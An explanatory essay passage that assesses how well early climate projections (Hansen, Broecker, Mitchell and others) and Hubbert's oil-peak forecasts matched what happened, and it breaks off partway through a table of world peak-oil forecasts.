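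They scored each projection in two ways. The temperature test compared the projected warming per decade with the measured warming, from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Four overestimated the warming: Scenarios A and B of 1988, a 1977 projection by the economist William Nordhaus, and one that Schneider published with Starley Thompson in 1981. Three underestimated it: Rasool and Schneider's, one of Hansen's 1981 scenarios, and Scenario C.

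In the temperature test, modellers score worse if they misjudged future emissions. Early modellers had little evidence to base emissions forecasts on. Zeke Hausfather told Popular Science, for *Early climate change models held up better than you think*, that some simply assumed carbon dioxide would rise by one percent a year. In eight of the 17 projections, radiative forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors) grew much faster or more slowly than it did in reality.

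The forcing test allows for this by dividing the warming by the change in forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Dividing a model's warming rate by the rate at which its forcing grows, then multiplying by 3.7, gives its implied response in degrees of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, that results from a doubling. If a model warms by 0.18°C per decade while its forcing grows by 0.37 watts per square metre per decade, its implied response is 1.8°C. The same calculation can be applied to observations, so the model can be compared with the measured world whatever the modeller assumed about emissions. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test. Rasool and Schneider's responded too weakly, while Scenario C and a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell responded too strongly. However, the formula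 does not work properly for Scenario C, because the forcing levels off after 2000 while the oceans are still warming in response to earlier increases.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect match scores 1, and a projection no better than assuming that the temperature would not change scores 0. A selection of the scores:

| Projection | Temperature test | Forcing test |
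|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

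People usually quote the result that 14 of the 17 projections pass the forcing test, which makes the projections look a little better than they were. The average score across all 17 is 0.69 on both tests. Eight projections score higher on the forcing test, eight score lower, and one scores the same. More projections pass the forcing test partly because it is easier to pass. The actual growth in forcing is uncertain, mainly because aerosols are hard to measure, and this uncertainty widens the margin within which a projection counts as a match.

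The 17 projections are not independent trials, because three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and all of them cover overlapping stretches of the same warming. Beating a forecast of no change was also a greater achievement for some projections than for others. In 1972 the published record showed cooling, so no change was a sensible guess. By 2001, extending the trend of the previous 30 years in a straight line would have come close to the warming that followed.

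The team estimates that one bias in the comparison makes the models' trends look about 7% too high. The models give air temperatures everywhere, but the measured record uses water temperatures over the sea, which rise a little more slowly.

### Hansen's middle scenario in numbers

Hansen presented the 1988 projections to the US Senate, and people have argued about them ever since. *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (Gavin Schmidt, 2018) examines Scenario B in detail. Schmidt works at the NASA institute that Hansen used to direct and is one of Hausfather's co-authors, so he is hardly neutral, but the numbers are public and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

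Hansen's group ran the model in about 1984. From then to 2017, Scenario B warms by 0.28°C per decade, while the measured rate was 0.19°C or 0.21°C, depending on the record. The projection was 0.08°C per decade above the midpoint of those records. Schmidt estimates that forcing in Scenario B grew 20–30% too fast, and Hausfather and colleagues put the excess at 27%. Dividing 0.28 by 1.27 gives 0.22°C, so overestimated forcing accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. The remaining 0.02°C probably comes from the model. Its climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, near the top of the Charney range, and Schmidt suggests that 3.6°C would have matched better.

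The share of the overestimate that came from forcing depends on the starting year. From 1988, when it was published, Scenario B overestimated warming by about 54%. Roughly half of that came from forcing that grew 27% too fast. The model also warmed about a fifth too much for each unit of forcing, which is close enough to pass the forcing test but means its physics was not exact.

The excess forcing came largely from CFCs. Hansen's group drew up the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and assumed that CFCs would keep increasing. CFCs are greenhouse gases, so the treaty also limited warming. Scenario B overestimated methane and nitrous oxide as well, but Schmidt calculates that this roughly balanced the warming influences the model left out.

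Some criticisms of the 1988 projections have been fairer than others. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the Cato Institute, told Congress in 1998 that Hansen's predictions had been wrong by 300%, and showed a graph from which he had removed Scenarios B and C. Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, made a fairer case in a comment under Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). He didn't blame Hansen for failing to foresee emissions, but he argued that A and B came nearest to the real path of carbon dioxide and that both "ran hot". Both did project too much warming, but the point is much weaker as a criticism of the model, because Hansen's group got the scenarios' carbon dioxide nearly right and their CFCs wrong.

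Hansen also told the senators that he was 99% sure the greenhouse effect was already warming the world. Many colleagues thought this was premature. Schmidt later compared the temperature record with simulations that included only natural causes, and found that real temperatures had been outside the natural range since about 1978.

The gap between Hansen's Scenario B and measured warming has narrowed since 2017. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives a measured trend of 0.23°C per decade since 1984, against 0.29°C for Scenario B. The gap narrowed because the world warmed faster while the projection hardly changed, so the narrowing doesn't show that Hansen's guess about emissions was right.

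### Broecker's near hit

Broecker's projection scored 0.85 on the temperature test, one of the better results, and he made it with a much simpler calculation than Hansen's. He made at least three errors, which roughly cancelled. He expected carbon dioxide to increase faster than it did, and he assumed that the Earth warms up at once, with no delay from the oceans. Both errors made the projected warming too high. He also left out all greenhouse gases except carbon dioxide, including methane and CFCs, which made it too low.

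Broecker's timing also had an odd basis. To explain why the world was cooling if carbon dioxide was warming it, he proposed a natural cycle and argued that the warming would show when the cycle turned. He inferred the cycle from a single ice core in Greenland, which is thin evidence about the whole planet. His forecast assumed that man-made dust was not an important cause of climate change, a condition people rarely repeat. In 2017 he published an article about climate predictions that are "right for the wrong reasons".

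He still deserves credit for his main point, that carbon dioxide would overwhelm whatever had caused the cooling, but the close agreement between the numbers was luck.

Mitchell's 1970 projection is a more extreme case. It has the second-best score on the temperature test but one of the worst on the forcing test, because its model was too sensitive and its forcing was too small, and the two errors offset each other. Manabe's projection shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. A 1972 paper by the British meteorologist John Sawyer is an exception among the early papers. It scored 0.83 on both tests, though Schmidt calls even that "somewhat fortuitous". Hansen's 1981 projection has the best temperature score of all, but according to RealClimate it underpredicts the longer trend because its model responded too weakly.

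### Has warming outrun the models?

The comparison by Hausfather and colleagues stops in 2017, and the years since have been hot. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at about 1.43°C above the 1850–1900 average. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) projected that 2026 would finish at about 1.52°C, with a 67% chance of beating the record set in 2024. That chance was 97% in the Berkeley Earth temperature record but under 20% in the record kept by Copernicus, the European climate service, so a forecast that 2026 would be the warmest year could prove right in one record and wrong in the other.

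Copernicus measured November 2026 at 2.05°C above pre-industrial levels. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, found that 45 climate models from about seven years earlier had projected the first month at 2°C for dates with a midpoint of 2034 (Associated Press, *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s*, NPR, 2026). But the Pacific was having a record El Niño, a natural warming of its tropical waters that usually adds about 0.2°C to the world's temperature and may add twice that this time. One month at the height of an El Niño can't show whether the models project warming too slowly.

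Trends are a better guide, but short-term trends can also mislead. Between 1998 and 2012, the world seemed to warm more slowly than models had projected, and critics emphasized the gap. Some of the gap came from a change in how ships and buoys measured sea temperature, and much of the rest was natural variation. The gap largely disappeared in the following years.

In *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 article on Skeptical Science, Hausfather shows that the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report match the warming since 1970 almost exactly on average. For trends that start after about 2002, however, the measured warming is faster than in 95% of the model runs. Over the last 15 years it was about 0.4°C per decade. Hausfather thinks natural variation probably explains part of this fast warming, since the period began with La Niña, the cool phase of the El Niño cycle,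 and ended with a warm spell.

In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) tried to remove natural variation by estimating and subtracting the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun on each month's temperature since 1950. The adjusted data showed an acceleration with over 98% confidence in all five temperature records, while the raw data did not show one with 95% confidence. In the adjusted data, the rate of warming rose in 2013 or 2014 from about 0.2°C per decade to between 0.34°C and 0.42°C. A smoother curve fitted to the same data gives a present rate of 0.25–0.29°C per decade, and Foster and Rahmstorf accept that the two results can't both be right. They prefer the higher figures because simple ten-year trends agree with them better.

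Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers their methods generally sound but objects that nobody can subtract the effect of El Niño perfectly and that their tests omit this uncertainty. He also found that average warming speeds up in the newest models, from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, after excluding models that respond implausibly strongly to carbon dioxide. So warming has probably accelerated, and it has been faster than in the models of 2004 but not above the range of the newest ones. Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate the human-caused part at 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025. They attribute the high rate to record emissions and to a fall in the aerosols that had been cooling the planet.

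Hansen disagrees with most of his colleagues about what this means. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, argue that climate sensitivity is high and that the cooling effect of aerosols was still growing between 1970 and 2005. If they are right, forcing grew more slowly in those decades than the standard estimates imply, and the Earth warmed more per unit of forcing. Models that passed the forcing test would then be too insensitive, and the good match since 1970 would be another case of errors that cancelled, on a larger scale than Broecker's. Better measurements of aerosols would do more to settle this than a few more hot years.

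Some of the newest figures about the future are forecasts, while others are extrapolations of a trend. Hausfather gives a 96% chance that 2027 will be the warmest year on record, at around 1.7°C. Newspapers reported that Foster and Rahmstorf had predicted the world would pass 1.5°C by 2030. Grant Foster replied, in a comment under Lenssen's article, that they had said only what would happen if the last decade's pace of warming continued, but they call the dates a forecast in their paper.

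### Beyond the global average

All these tests concern the average surface temperature of the whole planet, which is about the easiest thing for a climate model to get right because it depends mostly on how much energy the Earth gains and loses. Errors in where the heat goes tend to cancel in a global average but remain in projections for a single region.

The models behind the 2007 report were nearly perfect on the global average, but RealClimate notes that they "grossly underestimated" the changes in the Arctic, including the loss of sea ice. Above the tropics, models err the other way. Roy Spencer's *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* compared 39 models with satellites, weather balloons and other records of the air several kilometres up. All 39 showed faster warming than the measurements. Spencer, a long-standing critic of climate models, calls this an "epic" failure.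 That is an overstatement if he means the models as a whole, since the same kind of model does well at the surface. But it is hard to explain by chance why every model missed in the same direction.

Forecasts of the impacts of warming require even more assumptions. To predict how warming will affect a harvest, a forecaster has to get the local rainfall right and guess how farmers, seed companies and governments will respond.

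## Hubbert's 1956 forecast of the United States oil peak

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell's research laboratory in Houston, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He relied almost entirely on geology, which limits how much oil a country has, but prices, laws and inventions also affect how much of it people extract. Production peaked in 1970 and then fell for most of the next four decades, which made Hubbert famous. His name became attached to the idea of peak oil, the moment when production reaches its highest rate and begins a lasting decline because supply is limited. But the decline ended in 2008, and the country now produces far more oil than it did in 1970.

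### Drawing a curve with a known area

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from how fast oil production had grown. Between 1880 and 1930, US crude oil production grew by 7.9% a year, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings multiply production about a thousandfold, so no finite resource can support that pace for long. The first half of the oil the US had produced by the end of 1955 took 80 years to extract, and the second half took 16.

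Hubbert's method used two facts about a graph of annual oil production over time. The curve starts at zero and must return to zero when the oil is gone. The area under it, barrels per year multiplied by years, equals all the oil that will ever be produced, which geologists call the ultimately recoverable resource. A forecaster who knows that total and the production so far has limited freedom in drawing the rest of the curve.

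For the total, Hubbert started from an estimate by Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey, who had put the land area of the United States at 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because he thought it too low given recent production, then added 20 billion for oil under the sea, which made 150 billion. As a check, he converted another geologist's figure for all liquid fuels into crude oil alone and got 144 billion.

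He then counted squares on graph paper, each representing 25 billion barrels. The area under the whole curve could cover six squares. By the start of 1956 producers had extracted about 52 billion barrels, or 2.1 squares, so 3.9 were left. Production was about 2.4 billion barrels a year and still rising, and its eventual decline had to be slow because oil flows out of old fields more and more slowly.

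The remaining 98 billion barrels left little room for a later peak. When production falls by a constant percentage each year, the oil still to be produced equals the current annual rate divided by that percentage. If production had risen to 2.7 billion barrels a year in 1966, as on Hubbert's curve, producers would have extracted about 25 billion of those barrels by then, and the other 72 billion or so would have allowed a decline of just under 4% a year. If production had risen until 1976 and reached 3.2 billion, they would have extracted about 56 billion of them, and production would then have had to fall by almost 8% a year. Hubbert expected production to fall about as fast as it had grown, so he put the peak at about 1965.

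Hubbert also drew a curve for 200 billion barrels, in case 150 billion was too low. The extra 50 billion equalled eight fields the size of East Texas, a giant field discovered in 1930. But most of that oil would be produced after the peak, so the peak moved only to about 1970. He later calculated that even 300 billion barrels would have delayed it only to about 1978.

Hubbert gave no probability for either date, but his wording was confident. He wrote that with 150 billion barrels it was "almost impossible" to draw a significantly different curve. He knew that producers were recovering only about a third of the oil underground and that better methods would recover more, but he expected the methods to improve too slowly to move the peak and only to make the decline gentler. He also drew a curve for the whole world, with a peak at about 2000.

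Hubbert's main estimate put the peak five years too early. The 1970 date, which people usually cite as his forecast, came from a curve he drew to allow for error.

### The logistic equation

Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand, without a formula. From 1959 he used the logistic equation, which the mathematician Pierre François Verhulst had devised in the nineteenth century to describe population growth. Hubbert set out the derivation in a 1982 conference paper.

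Let Q be all the oil produced so far, U the ultimately recoverable resource and k a growth rate. Then:

annual production = kQ(1 − Q/U)

When Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows at a rate of about k a year. As Q approaches U, the bracket and production both shrink towards zero. Plotted against Q, production is a symmetrical parabola that peaks at Q = U/2, where the rate is kU/4.

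With U = 200 billion barrels and k = 6% a year, production peaks at 0.06 × 200 ÷ 4 = 3 billion barrels a year, when cumulative production Q reaches 100 billion barrels. At Q = 50 billion, production is 0.06 × 50 × 0.75 = 2.25 billion barrels a year, and it falls back to that rate at Q = 150 billion. The number of years until the peak is the natural logarithm of (U − Q)/Q, divided by k. Starting from 52.4 billion barrels at the beginning of 1956, this gives about 17 years and a peak in 1973. Hubbert's hand-drawn curve for the same total peaked three years earlier.

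The equation also offers a way to estimate U from production records. Dividing both sides by Q gives:

annual production ÷ Q = k − (k/U) × Q

The left-hand side is the year's production as a share of all production to date. Its plot against Q is a straight line that starts at k on the vertical axis and reaches zero where Q equals U. In the example above, the share is 4.5% at 50 billion barrels and 3% at 100 billion. It falls by 1.5 percentage points for every 50 billion barrels, so the line reaches zero at 200 billion. A forecaster with real data fits a line through the points and estimates U from where the line meets the horizontal axis.

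Hubbert came to distrust other people's estimates of how much oil the United States would ultimately produce. In the five years after his 1956 talk, published estimates rose from 150–200 billion barrels to as much as 590 billion, a figure from Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey. So in a 1962 report for the National Academy of Sciences, Hubbert used oil discoveries instead. Cumulative discoveries followed the same curve as cumulative production, but about 10.5 years earlier. Discoveries had peaked in about 1957, so he expected production to peak at about the end of the 1960s. His fitted equation gave a total of 170 billion barrels.

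By 1980 Hubbert had three estimates from different calculations, all between 162 and 165 billion barrels. He concluded in the 1982 paper that the Lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii) would produce about 163 billion barrels, give or take 2 billion. He allowed that better technology and undiscovered fields together might raise that by as much as 20%, or about 33 billion barrels. He wrote that estimates two or three times as large as his no longer deserved "scientific respectability".

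The agreement between the three figures was weaker evidence than it looked, because all three came from the record of past discoveries. The estimate from the straight-line plot can also change quickly. Hubbert's production figures for 1955 and 1971 give a line that reaches zero at about 210 billion barrels, but replacing 1971 with 1979 lowers that to about 173 billion.

In *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), the physicist Alfred Cavallo described a more basic problem. He fitted the logistic curve to the production data that Hubbert had in 1962, trying totals for eventual production from 150 to 600 billion barrels. All of them fitted almost equally well, scoring from 0.9946 to 0.9991 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The best fit was 150 billion, which put the peak in 1964. Hubbert had chosen 170 billion based on his own judgement and the opinions of other geologists. The early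 part of a logistic curve looks much the same whatever its total, so Hubbert could not work out from past production how much oil was left.

### What happened to US production

The 1970 peak was higher than Hubbert forecast. His upper curve reached 3 billion barrels a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, while the country produced 3.5 billion, almost a fifth more. Hubbert's own count for the Lower 48 states was 3.24 billion, only 8% above the forecast. His similar 1956 forecast for natural gas was also more accurate about the date of the peak than its height.

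| | Hubbert, 1956 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the oil peak | About 1965 or 1970 | 1970 |
| Oil production at the peak, billion barrels a year | 2.7 or 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Year of the gas peak | About 1970 | 1973 |
| Gas production at the peak, trillion cubic feet a year | 14 | 22.6 |
| All oil produced, billion barrels | 150 or 200 in total, ever | 239 by the end of 2021 |

After 1970, production fell more slowly than Hubbert had forecast. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* (2020), calculates that production in 2000 was 2.3 times the level on Hubbert's symmetrical curve. Alaska, which Hubbert had left out, produced about a sixth of the country's oil that year, so its output accounts for only part of the difference.

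Production fell to a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. It then rose because drillers had learned to extract oil from shale, a rock so dense that oil barely flows through it to an ordinary well. They drill down to the shale and then sideways through it, sometimes for miles, and pump in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock so that the oil can escape. Geologists call this unconventional oil, to distinguish it from the conventional oil that flows from ordinary wells.

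By 2018 the United States was producing 4 billion barrels a year, more than in 1970. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) puts production in 2019 at 4.5 billion barrels, more than six times the figure on Hubbert's upper curve for that year. Production averaged 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion barrels for the year, according to *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), an article by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. The EIA expected an average of 13.8 million barrels a day for 2026.

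Hubbert's curve was more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation for 2000 but less accurate for 2025. Production in the Lower 48 states rose fairly steadily from 2.4 billion barrels in 1955 to 3.24 billion in 1970. Extending that trend gives about 3.7 billion for 1979, when the true figure was 2.45 billion, and about 4.9 billion for 2000, when the whole country produced about 2.1 billion. Hubbert's curve was much closer for 2000, at about 0.9 billion. For 2025, the straight line gives about 6.3 billion, which is 1.3 billion too high, while Hubbert's upper curve is more than 4 billion too low.

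### Why the total was not fixed

The amount of oil in the ground is fixed for practical purposes, but the recoverable amount depends on extraction methods and the price of oil. If producers can recover a third of the oil and that third is 150 billion barrels, the rocks hold 450 billion. Recovering half instead would raise the recoverable total to 225 billion without any new discoveries. Higher prices also raise the total, because they make it profitable to drill deposits that would lose money at lower prices. Hubbert's U was therefore an estimate of what people could recover with the methods of about 1956.

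In 1949 the geologist A. I. Levorsen remarked that an undiscovered oil pool exists only as an idea in a geologist's mind, which Hubbert dismissed as metaphysics. Hubbert was right that opinions don't change the amount of oil underground, but an estimate of undiscovered oil does depend on where geologists think of looking and what drillers can do there. In 1957 the economist Richard Gonzalez predicted that an estimate of 150–200 billion barrels would prove too low because of better techniques and new discoveries, and thought 300 billion reasonable. Deming, who recounts both exchanges, notes that Gonzalez was the more accurate forecaster, though Hubbert received the honours.

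Hubbert's own paper included an example of this effect. Oil production in Illinois peaked around 1910, after geologists had found the fields they could detect from rocks at the surface. Prospectors then began using seismographs, which locate buried structures by their echoes, and a second, much higher peak followed in 1940. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois and wrote that a production curve may pass through "one or several maxima", but he drew a single peak for the country as a whole.

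Deming argues that this admission leaves any forecast from a single curve with little or no predictive value, which seems too strong. In a country with many oilfields, a new technique in one state need not cause a second national peak, and for decades none did in the United States. But Hubbert gave no reason to rule out a change large enough to affect the whole country, so his forecast assumed, without saying so, that none would happen.

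Production in the Lower 48 states kept falling even though oil prices quadrupled after Arab states stopped exports to the United States in October 1973. In his 1980 talk, Schanz said that old oilfields respond only weakly to higher prices because an operator can't easily redesign a field after years of production. But he also thought that better prices and technology would slowly add oil from difficult rocks to the usable total. He asked "how much and when", which nobody could answer at the time.

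Technology has since raised production even as prices fell. The average US oil price fell from $77 a barrel in 2024 to $65 in 2025, according to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026), but production still grew because operators got more oil from each well. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) reports that they also used fewer drilling rigs. Almost half of the country's oil came from the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, where companies have drilled for about a century.

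If oil production follows a logistic curve, annual production as a share of all production to date always falls. In the United States, that share fell to about 0.9% in 2008, then rose to almost 2% in 2019.

### Testing the bell curve in other places

The United States is one case, and people remember it because the forecast date was right. In *Testing Hubbert* (2006), Adam Brandt, then at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether oil production usually follows a bell curve. He collected production records from as early as 1859 up to 2004 for 139 regions, ranging from single US states to countries, continents and the whole world.

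Brandt compared the bell curve with two other shapes, one in which production rises and falls in straight lines, and one in which it grows by a constant percentage up to a sharp peak and then shrinks by a constant percentage. Each of the three shapes had a symmetrical version and a lopsided one, whose rise and fall could differ in steepness, making six curves. He used a computer to fit each curve to each region's data. He then scored the fits on closeness to the data, with a penalty for additional adjustable numbers, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits better. Where the scores were close, he chose by examining the errors himself.

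He excluded 16 regions, most of them because no curve with a single rise and fall made sense. Illinois was one, as was Iraq, where production had jumped up and down. The 16 regions produced only about 3% of the world's oil in 2004. He kept six doubtful cases, including Saudi Arabia and the former Soviet Union. Together, the excluded and doubtful regions produced 36%.

| Best-fitting curve | Symmetrical curves only, 123 regions | All six curves, 74 regions |
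|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical bell | 59 | 5 |
| Symmetrical straight lines | 26 | 6 |
| Symmetrical constant percentage | 26 | 7 |
| Lopsided bell | not compared | 14 |
| Lopsided straight lines | not compared | 10 |
| Lopsided constant percentage | not compared | 25 |
| No clear winner | 12 | 7 |

Among the symmetrical curves, the bell did best, though it was the best fit in slightly fewer than half of the regions. When the comparison included lopsided curves and left out 49 regions with too little data after their peak, the symmetrical bell fit best in only 5 of 74 regions. In 67 of the 74, production rose faster than it fell. The median rise was 7.8% a year and the median fall was 2.6%. Brandt also found almost no relation between a region's size and the quality of the fit, although Hubbert's followers had claimed that the bell fits large regions better because the irregularities of small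 ones cancel out.

The 139 regions overlap, so they provide less evidence than 139 independent regions would. Texas, for example, is counted on its own and as part of its group of states, the United States and the world. Brandt also tested how well the curves describe past production, not how well they forecast. He thought a symmetrical curve might be the sensible choice for a region that has not yet peaked, since nobody knows how steep its decline will be.

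But Brandt's results explain why the bell curve seemed to fit the United States so well. US production rose only 2.4 percentage points a year faster than it fell, about half the typical difference, so its history up to 2004 was unusually symmetrical. Straight lines also fitted it very well, and Brandt remarks that Hubbert would probably have become just as famous if he had drawn a triangle. US production began its second rise four years after the data end. Ohio, which Hubbert had presented in 1956 as an example of steady decline after a peak in the 1890s, set a new production record in 2019.

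### A correct theory or a lucky date

Hubbert's defenders can argue that his theory was correct for the oil he meant. His estimate covered crude oil that producers could extract with the methods of his day, and he listed oil from shale and tar sands separately. The shale deposits on his list were mostly a different kind, rock that has to be heated before it yields oil, but the same distinction applies. He expected those sources to supply liquid fuel after ordinary production declined. On this reading, his peak was real, and a new resource became available 38 years later.

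Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, provide some support for Hubbert's method. They applied it to data from a computer simulation they built of the world's oil. The method could estimate the total accurately as early as 20 years before the simulated peak, while the Geological Survey's method, which judges unexplored areas by their likeness to explored ones, gave totals that were too high. The experiment shows that Hubbert's method can work when there is a definite total to find, but not whether the real world has one.

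The production record does not fit this defence well. Production was already 2.3 times Hubbert's curve in 2000, when shale oil was negligible. By 2008 the country had produced nearly 200 billion barrels and was still producing 1.8 billion a year, almost all of it from ordinary wells. So before the shale boom began, the theory had already been wrong about the rate of decline and was about to be wrong about the total. Hubbert had expected better recovery to soften the decline, but he greatly underestimated by how much.

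Cavallo's explanation for the date of the peak, published in the Oil & Gas Journal, is more convincing and has as much to do with markets as with geology. In the early 1960s US wells could have produced about 50% more oil than they did, because state agencies limited production to keep prices up. Demand grew by 4.7% a year in the 1950s and 3.9% in the 1960s, and used up this spare capacity. Meanwhile, drillers were finding far fewer large fields. Imports were cheap and plentiful, so nobody had a strong reason to develop expensive oil at home. Hubbert had good data on reserves and discoveries, and the market stayed stable long enough that little else could upset the forecast.

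Hubbert's critics did worse on timing. If McKelvey's estimate of 590 billion barrels had been right, Hubbert's equations would have put the peak close to 2000. Many in the industry expected no shortage before then, but US production peaked in 1970 and the country came to depend heavily on imports. McKelvey became director of the Geological Survey, but the Carter administration, which had accepted Hubbert's view that oil was running out, pressed him to resign, and he left in January 1978. He was right that ingenuity would enlarge the resource, but that belief was no guide to when this would happen.

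Hubbert deserves credit for forecasting the date, but much less for the theory behind it. His date was accurate partly because he underestimated how much oil the country would ever produce. By the end of 2025 it had produced roughly 258 billion barrels. If Hubbert had used that number in 1956, his method would have put the peak in about 1975.

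## Dates set for a world peak in oil production

Geologists and oil companies also used Hubbert's reasoning to predict when world production would peak. The world is in one respect simpler to forecast than the United States, because it can't import cheap oil and leave its own in the ground. But Middle Eastern exporters have often held back production to support the price, and several publish reserve figures that outsiders cannot check. Most forecasters chose a year between 1985 and 2020, with a cluster around 2005 to 2010. Producers now supply about a quarter more liquid fuel than in 2005, though some of the forecasts are much more accurate if "oil" means only conventional oil.

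### Hubbert's dates for the world

In 1956 Hubbert assumed that the world would eventually produce 1,250 billion barrels of oil, and forecast a peak of 35 million barrels a day in about 2000. Actual crude production in 2000 was about 68 million barrels a day and still rising. Boyle and Bentley (2008), in *Global oil depletion*, list this forecast with about 30 later ones. In 1969 Hubbert forecast a peak in 1990 if the eventual total was 1,350 billion barrels, or in 2000, at 100 million barrels a day, if it was 2,100 billion. In 1977 he assumed a total of 2,000 billion and forecast a peak in 1996 if production grew without constraint, or a plateau until 2035 if it stayed flat.

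Between 1972 and 1981, Esso, Shell, the World Bank, Britain's Department of Energy and a report to the United Nations also expected a peak, a plateau or growing scarcity by about the turn of the century. Those that estimated the total recoverable oil put it between 1,900 and 2,500 billion barrels. Boyle and Bentley think most of these forecasters probably used Hubbert's findings or his general method, so their agreement added little support for his forecast.

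These forecasters were wrong mainly about demand. In 1979 Harry Warman of BP forecast that production outside the communist countries would peak in about 1985. He had a reasonable figure for the amount of oil, according to Boyle and Bentley, but he assumed that demand would keep growing. Instead, it fell by more than 10% after the price rise of 1979 and took 17 years to recover. The oil left unused in the 1980s was still available later, which delayed the peak even with the same total.

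### How Campbell and Laherrère reached their date

Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two geologists who had each worked in the oil industry for more than 40 years, revived the subject in the 1990s. In 1989 Campbell had estimated the world's recoverable oil at 1,575 billion barrels, which by the half-way rule put the peak in about 1997. In 1995 they wrote a study for the consultancy Petroconsultants that put the peak in about 2005, and in March 1998 they set out their case in Scientific American.

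Campbell and Laherrère began with reserves, the oil left in known fields. Trade journals reported 1,020 billion barrels, enough for 43 years at the rate of production then, but the two distrusted the figure. In the late 1980s six members of the exporters' cartel OPEC had raised their reserves by between 42% and 197% without any major discovery. Their export quotas depended partly on their reserves, so they had a motive to exaggerate. Another 59 countries reported exactly the same reserves in 1997 as in 1996, although they had pumped oil all year.

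Definitions of reserves also varied. Engineers might give a field a 90% chance of yielding 700 million barrels and a 10% chance of yielding 2,500 million more. American companies reported figures close to the lower estimate, and the former Soviet countries reported figures close to the higher one. Campbell and Laherrère used the amount each field had a 50% chance of yielding. They estimated reserves of 850 billion barrels from the Petroconsultants database, which covered some 18,000 fields.

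They then backdated discoveries. When a company raises its estimate for an old field, official statistics count the increase as new oil in the year of the revision. Campbell and Laherrère counted it in the year the field was found. On that basis, reserves were shrinking instead of growing. Discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s and averaged only 7 billion barrels a year in the 1990s, when the world was using more than three times that amount.

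They estimated how much oil was still to be found by plotting total discoveries against the number of exploratory wells. Drillers tend to find the largest fields first, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. They expected another 150 billion barrels to be found, based on this and other extrapolations.

The world had already produced about 800 billion barrels and had about 1,000 billion left, so the total came to 1,800 billion and the halfway point to 900 billion. At 23.6 billion barrels a year, producers would reach that point in about four years. But countries peak at different times, and for a while the Persian Gulf states could make up for declines elsewhere. Campbell and Laherrère therefore wrote that conventional production would begin to fall before 2010. They thought an error of a few hundred billion barrels would hardly matter. Another forecaster had assumed 55% more remaining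 oil and still expected a peak within 15 years.

Campbell and Laherrère expected 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over the next 60 years, an average of 32 million barrels a day, or about half of what the world was then producing. But they doubted that the industry could find the time and money to increase production quickly enough. The price of oil fell to $10 a barrel by the end of 1998, and Laherrère recalls in *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"* (2008) that people thought the two of them were crazy.

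### Thanksgiving Day and Hirsch's list

Kenneth Deffeyes, a retired Princeton professor and former Shell geologist, applied Hubbert's straight-line plot to world production. In the 2003 edition of his first book on the subject, he wrote that the peak would probably come "sometime during this decade". In his second book he chose Thanksgiving Day 2005, which was far too precise for a method that fits a line through yearly totals. He later moved the date to 16 December, according to Wikipedia's *Predicting the timing of peak oil*.

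Robert Hirsch, who led a 2005 study of peak oil for the US Department of Energy, collected other people's forecasts of the peak date. Issues in Science and Technology's *Peaking Oil Production* contains an early version of his table, with dates from 12 sources ranging from 2006 to "no visible peak". Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)* reproduces a longer list of 22 forecasts made between 2003 and 2008. Most of these forecasters had expressed some uncertainty, which the list leaves out.

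The table compares the main dated forecasts with production of crude oil in the year chosen.

| Forecaster | Date of peak | World crude output in that year, million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | About 2000 | 68 |
| Hubbert, 1969 | 1990 or 2000 | 60 or 68 |
| Hubbert, 1977 | 1996 | 64 |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1995 | About 2005 | 73.9 |
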